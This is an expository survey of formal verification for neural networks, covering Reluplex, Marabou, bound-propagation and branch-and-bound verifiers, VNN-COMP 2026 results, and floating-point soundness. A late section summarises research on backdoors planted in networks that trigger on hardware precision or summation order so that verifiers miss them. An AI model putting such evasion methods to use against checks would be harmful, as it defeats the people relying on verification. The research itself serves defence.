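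The first experiment compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programming. It used two of the networks and eight simple queries about whether some output can reach a given value. Every solver had four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved (of 8) | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | none solved |
| Z3 | 0 | none solved |
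| MathSAT | 2 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
| Yices | 2 | 1 s and 37 s |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 s to 93 s |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to their lack of direct support for ReLU and their use of exact fractions, which is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. Reluplex used floating-point numbers, so the gap between it and the SMT solvers does not measure the effect of the ReLU predicate alone. Gurobi is a better comparison because it also uses floating-point numbers. According to its logs, it solved a query quickly if no case split was necessary and ran out of time otherwise.

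All eight queries were satisfiable, so the experiment compared how fast the solvers find solutions, not how fast they prove that none exist. Postponing splits should help most with finding solutions.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

The second experiment included many such proofs. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four on most or all of the networks and six on a single network each. In the table, "clear" stands for the advisory "clear of conflict", and the times are totals over the networks for which Reluplex gave an answer.

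| | Situation | Required output | Result | Hours | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder | score of "clear" is at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | same as 1 | "clear" is not the worst choice | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3 | intruder directly ahead, approaching | "clear" is not the best choice | 42 proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
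| 4 | intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | "clear" is not the best choice | 42 proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right | proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | intruder far away | clear | proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | large vertical separation | no strong turn | timeout | – | – |
| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | clear or weak left | violated | 11.1 | 116,697 |
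| 9 | intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | strong left | proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | intruder far away | clear | proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Of the 171 queries, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36, and gave no answer for the other 5. The answers took about ten days of computing in total. On average, a proof of property 4 took five minutes and a proof of property 1 took more than two and a half hours.

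Property 1 needed about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2^300 combinations of phases. For each property, the maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested, was between 21 and 69, so most of the 300 ReLUs were not split in any one branch.

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable, but the violation of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advisory differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

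A third experiment tested local robustness on one network, with five input points and five sizes of neighbourhood. Reluplex proved robustness in 19 of the 25 cases and found a counterexample in the other 6. Larger neighbourhoods usually took much longer to check. For one input point, the proof took 6 seconds when inputs could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when they could change by up to 0.1. For another, the network was robust to changes of up to 0.025 but not 0.05.

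### What Reluplex left open

Earlier tools had verified networks with at most 20 hidden units, so verifying one with 300 was a large step. Networks for recognising images were still much larger, and Katz and colleagues named scalability as the first thing to improve. They hoped for better strategies for choosing which rule to apply and for stronger conflict analysis.

The proof that Reluplex is correct assumes exact arithmetic, but the program rounded its numbers. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and recomputed the tableau if the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. They suggested repeating the final steps in exact arithmetic, or producing proofs that a separate program could check.

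The method also depends on ReLU being piecewise linear. Katz and colleagues expected it to extend to other piecewise linear functions, such as the maximum of several inputs. It does not extend directly to smooth curves like the logistic function, because no finite number of splits turns a curve into linear constraints.

The ten properties concern single advisories. Proving that following the advisories prevents collisions would also require a model of how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues proposed combining Reluplex with existing work that had done this for a table-based controller.

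### From Reluplex to Marabou

In 2019 a larger group that included several of the same researchers released Marabou, a new implementation of the procedure. The 2017 prototype relied on GLPK, an open-source linear programming solver, whereas Marabou had its own simplex engine. Marabou initially supported ReLU and the maximum function.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how much of the original design had changed five years later. Marabou still follows the DPLL(T) scheme with postponed splits, but its default procedure between splits is now DeepSoI instead of Reluplex. DeepSoI scores each assignment by how far it is from satisfying the piecewise linear constraints, then searches for an assignment with score 0 while keeping the linear constraints satisfied. Reluplex repairs one pair at a time, which can break another, whereas DeepSoI tries to reduce the total violation.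 This resembles the earlier proposal to choose simplex pivots by the sum of all bound violations. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex in experiments and provably converges to a satisfying assignment if one exists.

Marabou 2.0 also makes splits faster by introducing extra variables before the search starts. Adding an equation such as v = z during the search would force the simplex engine to recompute its tableau. For a ReLU, one can define a = v − z and require a ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0. The active phase is then the bound a ≤ 0, and the inactive phase is the bound v ≤ 0. Each split therefore changes only bounds, as in Dutertre and de Moura's 2006 solver. The change cut the running time of the simplex engine by more than half.

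Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries, with one processor core and a one-hour limit per query. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. Part of the gain came from methods that follow bounds through the network layer by layer, which developers of other verifiers had introduced in the meantime. Marabou 2.0 can also produce proofs of its "unsatisfiable" answers. Work on full clause learning, which had made SAT solvers so effective, was still in progress.

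Because Marabou accepts arbitrary linear constraints alongside the network, researchers have used it for queries about more than one run of a network. One group searched for infinite loops in a robot's navigation system. Their query contained k copies of the network, linked each copy's output to the next copy's input through the robot's movement, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops, some of which also occurred on the real robot. Another group checked whether users of Decima, a network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, could get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they need. Marabou proved this was impossible for most of the job profiles examined and found that it was possible for some.

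The original procedure is still in use. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it to a network that recognises handwritten digits. They run Reluplex only on the last, fully connected part of the network, and allow small changes to the features that the earlier layers compute. A proof of robustness to these changes does not directly bound how much the image's pixels may change.

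## Specialised verifiers and the yearly competition, 2017 to 2026

Reluplex applies the simplex method to a system of linear constraints throughout its search, which is slow for large networks. Since 2017, most new verifiers have relied on a faster calculation that bounds the network's output. If the bound rules out a violation, the verifier has proved the property for that part of the search, but if it is too loose, the verifier has to split the problem into cases and try again.

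### From intervals to triangles

Interval arithmetic gives the bounds that take the least computation. It computes each unit's range from the ranges of the units before it, as Reluplex did to settle phases. In the running example, v1 and v2 each lie between 0 and 1 and v3 is 0, so the output y = v1 + v2 − v3 is at most 2.

The true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic overshoots because it treats v1 and v2 as independent, but v1 can be 1 only if x2 is 0, and v2 can be 1 only if x2 is 1.

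Rüdiger Ehlers's verifier Planet, which appeared in the same year as Reluplex, keeps track of such connections with a *relaxation*. This is a set of linear constraints that allows everything a ReLU does and some things it does not. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the constraints on its output v are

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The points (z, v) that satisfy these inequalities form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The two lower edges are the ReLU's graph. A unit is *unstable* if its bounds allow both phases. *Stable* units need no relaxation because their bounds allow only one phase.

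In the example, only the first unit is unstable. Its upper constraint is v1 ≤ (z1 + 1)/2, and since v2 = x2 and v3 = 0, we get

y = v1 + x2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 3/2.

In the relaxation, y reaches 3/2 at x1 = x2 = 1 with v1 = 1/2, although the real ReLU returns 0 there. Query A is whether y can exceed 1, so a bound of 3/2 does not settle it. Splitting on the first unit settles it, because y equals x1 in the active phase and x2 in the inactive phase.

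| Method | Upper bound on y | Does it refute Query A? |
|---|---|---|
| intervals | 2 | no |
| triangle relaxation | 3/2 | no |
| triangle relaxation after one case split | 1 in both branches | yes |

On a square of side h in the corner where both inputs are 1, the triangle relaxation gives the bound 1 + h/2. Cutting the input box into small squares can therefore prove that y stays below 1.001, but it cannot prove that y never exceeds 1, however small the squares are.

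### Bound propagation

The triangle relaxation turns the search for a bound into a linear program, which an ordinary solver can handle. A verifier needs bounds for every hidden unit, though, and solving a linear program for each one takes too long in a large network. *Linear bound propagation* gives slightly weaker bounds without a solver. It keeps one line below each unstable ReLU and one line above it. To find an upper bound on the output, it proceeds as follows:

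1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values.
2. Replace each value that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each value that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Express the result in terms of the previous layer and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum larger.

For the running example, this gives (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 and then 3/2, the same as the linear program.

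The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line can be v ≥ α·z for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the best slope depends on the property. Suppose we want to prove that y ≥ x1. The lower line gives

y − x1 ≥ α·(x1 − x2) + x2 − x1 = (1 − α)·(x2 − x1),

which can be as low as −(1 − α). With α = 1 the bound is 0 and the proof succeeds, while with α = 0 the bound is −1 and the proof fails. To prove y ≥ x2, the best slope is 0.

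The α-CROWN method adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a bad choice can make a proof fail but cannot lead to a proof of a false property. The calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly and for many cases at once.

Even the best slopes cannot give tighter bounds than the linear program. Nor can any other method that relaxes each unit separately into linear constraints on its own input and output, because the triangle is already the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Constraints on several units together can overcome it. In the running example, v1 + v2 ≤ 1 holds on the whole box and would refute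 Query A without a split, but the separate constraints on each unit do not imply it.

Finding such constraints for all units takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz look for them only among a few units, chosen with the heuristics that verifiers normally use to decide where to split. Adding the method to Marabou let it solve 49% more robustness queries about networks that recognise handwritten digits, in 17% less time.

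### Branch and bound

An inconclusive bound may be a false alarm, meaning that the relaxation allows a violation but the network does not. As *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains, *branch and bound* splits a problem only when this happens. For a ReLU network the procedure is:

1. Compute bounds on the output. If they exclude a violation, close this branch.
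2. Otherwise, look for an input that violates the property. If one turns up, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and create two new branches, one for each phase.
4. Continue until every branch is closed.

Rudy Bunel and colleagues described this scheme in 2018 as a framework that also covers earlier verifiers such as Reluplex and Planet. The scheme is similar to DPLL(T), the method behind SMT solvers.

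| DPLL(T) | Branch and bound |
|---|---|
| the engine guesses whether an atomic formula is true | the verifier splits on a unit's phase |
| the theory solver finds a contradiction | the bounds exclude a violation |
| the theory solver deduces further literals | the tighter bounds make other units stable |
| the engine learns a clause and backjumps | no counterpart in the basic scheme |
| the theory solver checks a complete assignment exactly | a linear program decides a branch with no unstable units left |

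The check at each branch can be incomplete for the same reason that a theory solver need not find every contradiction early. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is correct as long as the check never closes a branch that contains a violation. The procedure is complete if it gives an exact answer for every branch whose phases are all fixed.

The leading branch-and-bound verifier is α,β-CROWN, developed at several universities, including the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It runs bound propagation on a GPU for many branches in parallel. The β in its name refers to multipliers that add the constraints from case splits to the bound calculation.

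To see why it needs them, take the property y ≥ x1 again, in the branch where the first unit is inactive. There v1 = 0, so y − x1 = x2 − x1, and the input box alone allows this to be −1. The split also requires z1 = x1 − x2 ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the term β·z1 is zero or negative, so adding it to y − x1 can only lower the value. A lower bound on the sum

x2 − x1 + β·(x1 − x2) = (1 − β)·(x2 − x1)

is therefore also a lower bound on y − x1. With β = 1 it is 0, which proves the property in this branch. The verifier finds good values of β by gradient ascent, as it does for α.

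The program has since gained several other methods, including cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation, and an integer programming mode for small networks. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) added a method that uses linear constraints to discard parts of the search region and tighten the bounds of hidden units. In Query A, for example, a violation requires (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 > 1, so the verifier can ignore the half of the box where x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The α,β-CROWN team reported that this method reduced problem size and running time by over 50% on one family of hard problems about controller stability (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

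### NeuralSAT: learning from closed branches

Basic branch and bound does not record why a branch failed. Duong and colleagues built NeuralSAT to restore this part of DPLL(T). Their verifier gives each hidden unit a Boolean variable that is true if the unit is active. The initial clauses state only that each unit is active or inactive, which is always true, so at first the Boolean engine has nothing to reason with. All its information comes from the theory solver, which does the following whenever the engine fixes some phases:

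- It checks with a linear program whether the fixed phases, the input range and the violation are compatible, leaving out the ReLUs whose phases are still open.
- It uses the linear program to tighten the input ranges, then computes bounds for the hidden units and the output by bound propagation.
- It reports a conflict if the output bounds exclude a violation.
- If they do not, it looks for open units whose bounds now settle their phase, and passes these phases to the engine.

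Duong and colleagues illustrate the search with a network that has two hidden units, here called a and b:

a = ReLU(−x1/2 + x2/2 + 1), b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = −a + b − 1.

The inputs satisfy −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2, and the property is y ≤ 0. The query therefore contains y > 0.

| Step | Phases fixed | Bound on y | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | y ≤ 1 | a violation is possible, so the engine guesses that b is inactive |
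| 2 | b inactive | y ≤ −1 | conflict, and the engine learns the clause "b is active" |
| 3 | b active | y ≤ 1/2 | the input of a is at least 1/2, so a must be active |
| 4 | a and b active | y ≤ −1/2 | conflict with no guess left to withdraw, so the query is unsatisfiable |

In step 3, an active b requires x1 + x2 > 1. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be positive, which gives the bound on a's input. So one guess settles all four combinations of phases.

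On larger problems, the engine combines clauses to find out which guesses caused a conflict. Suppose it has the following clauses about the phase variables p1 to p5:

- ¬p1 ∨ p2
- ¬p2 ∨ p4
- ¬p1 ∨ p3 ∨ p5
- ¬p3 ∨ ¬p4.

The engine made p5 false with its third guess and p1 true with its sixth. The clauses then force p2, p4 and p3 to be true, which violates the last clause. The engine works backwards from that clause, replacing each forced variable with the reason it was forced. Replacing p3 gives ¬p4 ∨ ¬p1 ∨ p5, and replacing p4 and then p2 gives ¬p1 ∨ p5. This clause contains no variable from the fourth or fifth guess, so the engine drops those guesses, returns to the third and makes p1 false.

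NeuralSAT also restarts its search when it has processed too many cases (such as 300) or run for too long (such as 50 seconds). After a restart, it tries a different order of guesses but keeps the learned clauses. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would do little for verifiers that don't learn clauses, since these would start again with no new information. On a set of hard problems, clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more. It also clearly outperformed Marabou, which did not learn clauses.

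Short conflict clauses are harder to find with bound propagation than with simplex. Bound propagation combines the effects of all the fixed phases into one number, so the easiest clause to record is one that negates every guess on the branch. Within the same search, this clause excludes only a branch that is already closed, but it can still save work in another query or after a restart, when the guesses come in a different order.

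### Reusing conflicts in related queries

Verifiers often answer many similar queries about one network, for example in a binary search for the largest robust radius around an input. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) extended Marabou to keep learned clauses from one such query to the next.

One query *refines* another if both concern the same network and the first query's input and output regions lie within the second's. Every solution of the first query then also solves the second, so a combination of phases that is impossible in the second is impossible in the first, and clauses learned in the second remain valid in the first. In the running example, Query A (y > 1) refines Query B (y ≥ 1/2), so a verifier may use clauses from B when solving A. Using clauses from A when solving B would be unsound, because a combination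 of phases that cannot produce an output above 1 may still produce one of at least 1/2.

In a binary search over radii, each query therefore inherits clauses only from queries with larger radii. After computing bounds for a branch, Marabou uses a SAT solver to check whether the phases fixed so far are consistent with the inherited clauses. The solver can close the branch or derive further phases.

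Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| largest robust radius for 1,000 images of digits | 315.6 s on average, 160 solved | 233.5 s on average, 185 solved |
| 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, splitting the input region after each timeout | 84.1 s on average, 489 solved | 43.9 s on average, 491 solved |
| smallest set of pixels that fixes a network's answer about a traffic sign | 848.5 pixels on average | 844.2 pixels on average |

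The speedups are 1.35 for the first task and 1.92 for the second. On the third task the final result hardly changed, although the verifier usually reached small sets of pixels sooner. Only 70 of the 1,000 traffic sign images produced conflicts to reuse, and the averages cover those 70.

The verifier used few of the clauses it stored. In the first task it recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but these conflicts closed a branch or settled a phase only about 8 times. These gains were measured against Marabou without reuse, so they don't show how much the method would help a faster verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

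### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools from 11 teams on rented machines of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks, each with its own time limits. The networks ranged from small controllers to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Several used activation functions other than ReLU.

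A tool receives 10 points for a correct answer within the time limit, nothing for a timeout and −150 for a wrong answer. Faster answers earn no extra points. The organisers scale the points for each benchmark so that the best tool has 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total.

If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A separate rule covers results within a small numerical tolerance. Many queries came in a new input format, VNN-LIB 2.0.

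These are the results of nine of the tools in the regular track:

| Tool | Score | Violations found | Properties proved | Errors listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | none |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | none |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | none |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
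| nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner answered about 94% of the queries. It had also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, came third.

SuperSimple's results show how much of the benchmark set is easy. The tool looks for counterexamples by following the network's gradient, then tries bound propagation once, without case splits. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. A simple tool therefore falls behind the best one mostly in proving properties, where the search over cases matters.

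The error column combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so it is not a count of false proofs. Agate's author attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The column can also miss false proofs, because a wrong "unsatisfiable" is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs and searches for extreme values. Its author describes its "unsatisfiable" answers as unsound, since the search may miss a violation, but it received credit for 204 of them and has only two errors in the list. The organisers eventually want to require proofs of "unsatisfiable" answers.

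The new verifier Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines its own GPU-based branch and bound with known methods, including integer programming and bound propagation with adjustable slopes. It solved 98% as many queries as α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research by several groups. Stony Brook's older verifier nnenum, which runs without a GPU, came eleventh.

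Marabou, the direct successor of Reluplex, did not enter in 2025 or 2026, although its team had contributed one of the benchmarks and its developer Haoze Wu was one of the organisers. The results therefore contain no direct comparison between Marabou and the current leaders.

### ACAS Xu, nine years later

In 2017 Reluplex needed about ten days of computing to answer 166 queries about the ACAS Xu networks. In the 2026 competition each tool was allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 queries about the same networks, or six hours in total.

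α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each answered all 186, proving 139 properties and finding 47 violations. NeuralSAT proved the same 139 and found 44 violations. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, but GPUs do not explain all of it, because nnenum also answered 183 queries correctly using only ordinary processors, with one error.

These networks no longer separate the best tools, so the organisers have added harder problems. One new benchmark uses six image classifiers that their developers trained to be easy to verify. To prepare it, Konstantin Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness queries, and about 5% timed out. He then chose 60 queries of varying difficulty for the competition, where α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck solved 33.

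Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more unstable units. This makes the same property harder to prove, which suggests that the difficulty depends more on the number of unstable units than on the function the network computes.

### SMT solving or optimisation?

One can read these results as a success for the ideas behind SMT solvers. Like a DPLL(T) solver, the leading verifiers search over phases, deduce further phases from bounds and close whole branches at once. NeuralSAT adds learned clauses, and Elsaleh and colleagues reuse them across queries.

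Even α,β-CROWN has something similar to conflict clauses in its cutting planes, some of which it infers from its own search. Let b1 and b2 be 0 or 1 according to the phases of two units, and let p1 and p2 mean that b1 = 1 and b2 = 1. The clause ¬p1 ∨ ¬p2 is then equivalent to the inequality b1 + b2 ≤ 1, so a cutting plane can record the same information as a conflict clause and also tighten the bounds.

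The other reading is that general optimisation methods have displaced SMT solvers. Branch and bound comes from operations research and is older than SMT solving. The competition winner maximises bounds by gradient ascent on a GPU, and NeuralSAT, the only entrant whose developers describe it as a DPLL(T) solver, came fourth.

Treating verification as optimisation also suggests improvements that are hard to see from the logical formula. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) checks robustness by minimising the margin between the correct class and another class, and uses the fact that minimising doesn't always need a case split. In the running example, minimising y pushes v1 down onto the lower edges of the triangle, where the relaxation agrees with the ReLU, so the linear program is exact. Maximising y pushes v1 up into the triangle and does need a split.

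On this basis, Xu and colleagues halve the number of 0/1 variables for the last hidden layer, then apply the same step to earlier layers in turn to tighten the bounds. Their verifier reduced the share of timeouts by up to 53% compared with Marabou and up to 40% compared with β-CROWN.

The evidence favours optimisation for the arithmetic, since the best tools now close branches mainly by bound propagation instead of simplex. The evidence is less clear for the search, because the competition compares whole programs, which also differ in their bounds, engineering and use of hardware. Clause learning helped when researchers measured it alone or with restarts, but nobody has shown that it would help the fastest verifiers as much.

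## Real numbers in the proof, machine numbers in the program, 2018 to 2026

Most of the verifiers in the 2026 competition prove properties of a function on the real numbers, but the program that runs on a device computes with machine numbers and rounds after almost every operation. The symbol + therefore means exact addition in the query and rounded addition in the program, so a formula that is unsatisfiable over the real numbers may be satisfiable over machine numbers.

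Verifiers also round their own calculations, as Reluplex did. A verifier can avoid the resulting errors by checking its results in exact fractions, but its proof would still be about a network that computes with real numbers, while the network people run computes with machine numbers.

### A different meaning for +

A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 significant digits, and the 32-bit format, which most neural networks use, keeps 24. After each operation the processor rounds the exact result to the nearest number in the format. If two are equally near, it normally picks the one whose last digit is 0.

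Between 2^53 and 2^54, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. The number 2^53 + 1 is halfway between two of them and rounds to 2^53. A program that computes (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 therefore gets 0, although the answer in linear real arithmetic (LRA) is 1. If the program computes (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 instead, it gets 1. Machine addition is not *associative*, so the result can depend on which addition comes first.

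Solvers for LRA routinely rely on associativity and similar laws. For example, a simplex solver may pivot by rewriting s = x + y as x = s − y. If x = 1 and y = 2^53, the machine computes s = 2^53, and then s − y is 0 instead of 1.

A very small network shows the consequence:

y = ReLU(x + 2^24) − 2^24, with 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1.

Over the reals, the ReLU is always active and y = x, so the output is never below 1/2. Any correct solver for LRA will therefore report that the query with y < 1/2 is unsatisfiable. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 plus any number between 0 and 1 rounds to 2^24. The program returns 0 for every input in the range, so every input violates the property, even though the proof over the reals is correct.

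### Verified networks that misbehave

Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, but a small rounding error is enough if the network's decision is close. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, give a general argument that close decisions always exist. The *margin* of a class is its lead over the strongest other class. For a fixed class, the smallest margin in the neighbourhood of an image changes continuously as the image changes. It is positive for an image that the network robustly recognises as that class and negative for an image of another class, so for some image in between it is positive but smaller than any rounding error. A verifier over the reals correctly calls the network robust around that image, but the program may misclassify one of its neighbours.

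Jia and Rinard found counterexamples to verified robustness in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. They changed the brightness of an image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer programming, only just reported robustness, then searched nearby for an image that the running network classified differently. They had to search separately for each of five PyTorch implementations of the same layer type, because the rounding errors differed between them.

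According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores numerical precision. Cordeiro and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a counterexample over the reals is not a counterexample for the program. Researchers have reported such cases on competition benchmarks.

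These results leave open how often rounding matters in a network that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this with a formally verified robustness checker that calculates in exact fractions, so all the rounding happens in the network. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for neighbourhoods with a radius between about 4·10^−8 and 2·10^−6. At the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none.

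The result changed when Murray altered the weights so that one layer adds a large constant and the next cancels it, as in the small network above. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the checker still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two classifiers, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false. Rounding is therefore a small risk for an honestly trained 32-bit network but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source, and a verifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish the two.

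### A program with several meanings

A verifier could copy the program's rounding if it knew the order of the operations, but that order is often unknown. Each unit adds up hundreds of products. Cordeiro and colleagues list several reasons why two runs of the same network may add them differently:

- ONNX, the file format that the competition uses for networks, does not fix the order.
- Parallel hardware can change it from one run to the next.
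- Libraries choose between several algorithms for the same layer.
- Some systems merge layers to save time.

The symbol for a long sum has more than one allowed interpretation, as 1/0 does in the SMT-LIB theory of the reals. A property of the deployed network has to hold under every interpretation that the hardware and software might use.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity exploited this in 2025. As Murray describes their work, they planted backdoors that respond to the computer on which the network runs, for instance to its precision or its order of summation, instead of to a particular input. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 can detect precision, since it gives 0 in 32-bit numbers and 1 in 64-bit numbers. The sum of 2^53, 1 and 1 can detect order:

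| Order of summation | 64-bit result | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

The interval arithmetic in the last column rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, a standard precaution against a verifier's own rounding errors. Both ranges contain the true sum, 2^53 + 2, so the method is sound for the reals. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the program adds in the first, the program's result falls outside the verifier's range. If the network uses that difference to switch on a hidden part, the verifier's analysis misses the case where that part is active.

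Szász and colleagues concluded that no existing verifier was sound for floating-point programs, because a sound verifier would have to analyse the network in the environment where it runs. This may be too sweeping, since Murray counts two bound propagation methods, DeepZ (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), as sound for floating-point execution, and the GPU version of DeepPoly widens its bounds to allow for every order of summation. The criticism does apply to the best-known tools, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum and NNV, which Murray lists as assuming real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations.

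### Floating-point numbers as a theory

The most direct remedy is to write the query in a theory whose numbers are the machine's numbers. SMT-LIB has such a theory, in which every addition takes a rounding mode as an extra argument. The query about the small network becomes:

```
(set-logic QF_FP)
(declare-const x Float32)
(define-fun c () Float32 ((_ to_fp 8 24) RNE 16777216.0))
(define-fun half () Float32 ((_ to_fp 8 24) RNE 0.5))
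(define-fun one () Float32 ((_ to_fp 8 24) RNE 1.0))
(assert (fp.leq half x))
(assert (fp.leq x one))
(assert (fp.lt (fp.sub RNE (fp.add RNE x c) c) half))
(check-sat)
```

The constant c is 2^24, and RNE means rounding to the nearest number, with ties to even. The ReLU does not appear because its input is always positive. A solver should return "sat", whereas the same query over the reals is unsatisfiable.

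The theory of floating-point arithmetic describes the program exactly, but it lacks the laws that make linear real arithmetic (LRA) easy to solve. Simplex no longer applies, so solvers usually translate each operation into a Boolean circuit and give the result to a SAT solver. A network with 100,000 weights needs about 100,000 multiplication circuits. Jia and Rinard note that SMT solvers can in principle model floating-point arithmetic exactly, but that all those then used for neural networks sacrificed this exactness for speed.

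Another way to reach the same theory is to write the network as a C program, which makes the order of operations explicit, and use a general verifier for C. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this approach, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. The benchmark exposes, for example, that the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), sometimes falls as x rises in 32-bit numbers, although it always rises over the reals. This happens because a tiny increase in x can make 1 + |x| round up to the next machine number, so the denominator grows proportionally more than x. According to Murray, the C verifiers solve few of the benchmark's problems. The largest network in the 2026 competition has about 800 times as many parameters as the benchmark's largest.

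### Bit vectors for quantised networks

Another option is to change the network so that its arithmetic is easier to describe. A *quantised* network stores its weights and values as short integers, often of 8 bits, each representing a multiple of a fixed fraction. Developers quantise networks to save memory and time, but it also helps verification, because integer addition is associative as long as no sum overflows.

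The natural theory here is that of *bit vectors*, which are strings of bits of a fixed length. Its functions include processor operations, such as addition with a fixed number of digits and the bitwise "and". Suppose 8 bits represent the multiples of 1/64 from −2 to 127/64. The running example, which computes the larger of two inputs, has only the weights 1, −1 and 0, so no value needs rounding, and no sum overflows on the box. Query A (can the output exceed 1?) therefore remains unsatisfiable, and Query B (can it reach 1/2?) remains satisfiable.

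Other weights cause trouble. Consider the network

y = ReLU(x/2) + ReLU(x/2), with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

Over the reals, y = x/2 + x/2 = x, so the property y ≤ x holds. If x = 1/64, each half is 1/128, which the machine arithmetic cannot represent. If the arithmetic rounds ties upwards, each half becomes 1/64 and the output is 2/64, twice the input. A verifier that works with real numbers would miss this violation.

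Bit-vector solvers, like floating-point solvers, reduce the problem to Boolean circuits, so they cannot use the relaxations that make modern verifiers fast. Researchers also encode quantised networks as integer programs, which can be much quicker. Verifying a network with single-bit weights and values sometimes becomes a plain SAT problem. In each case the guarantee covers only the quantised network, not the floating-point original.

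### Real arithmetic with an error margin

The third choice keeps the real numbers and adds a bound on the rounding error. As long as nothing overflows, the rounded sum r of two 32-bit numbers a and b satisfies

|r − (a + b)| ≤ 2^−24·|a + b|.

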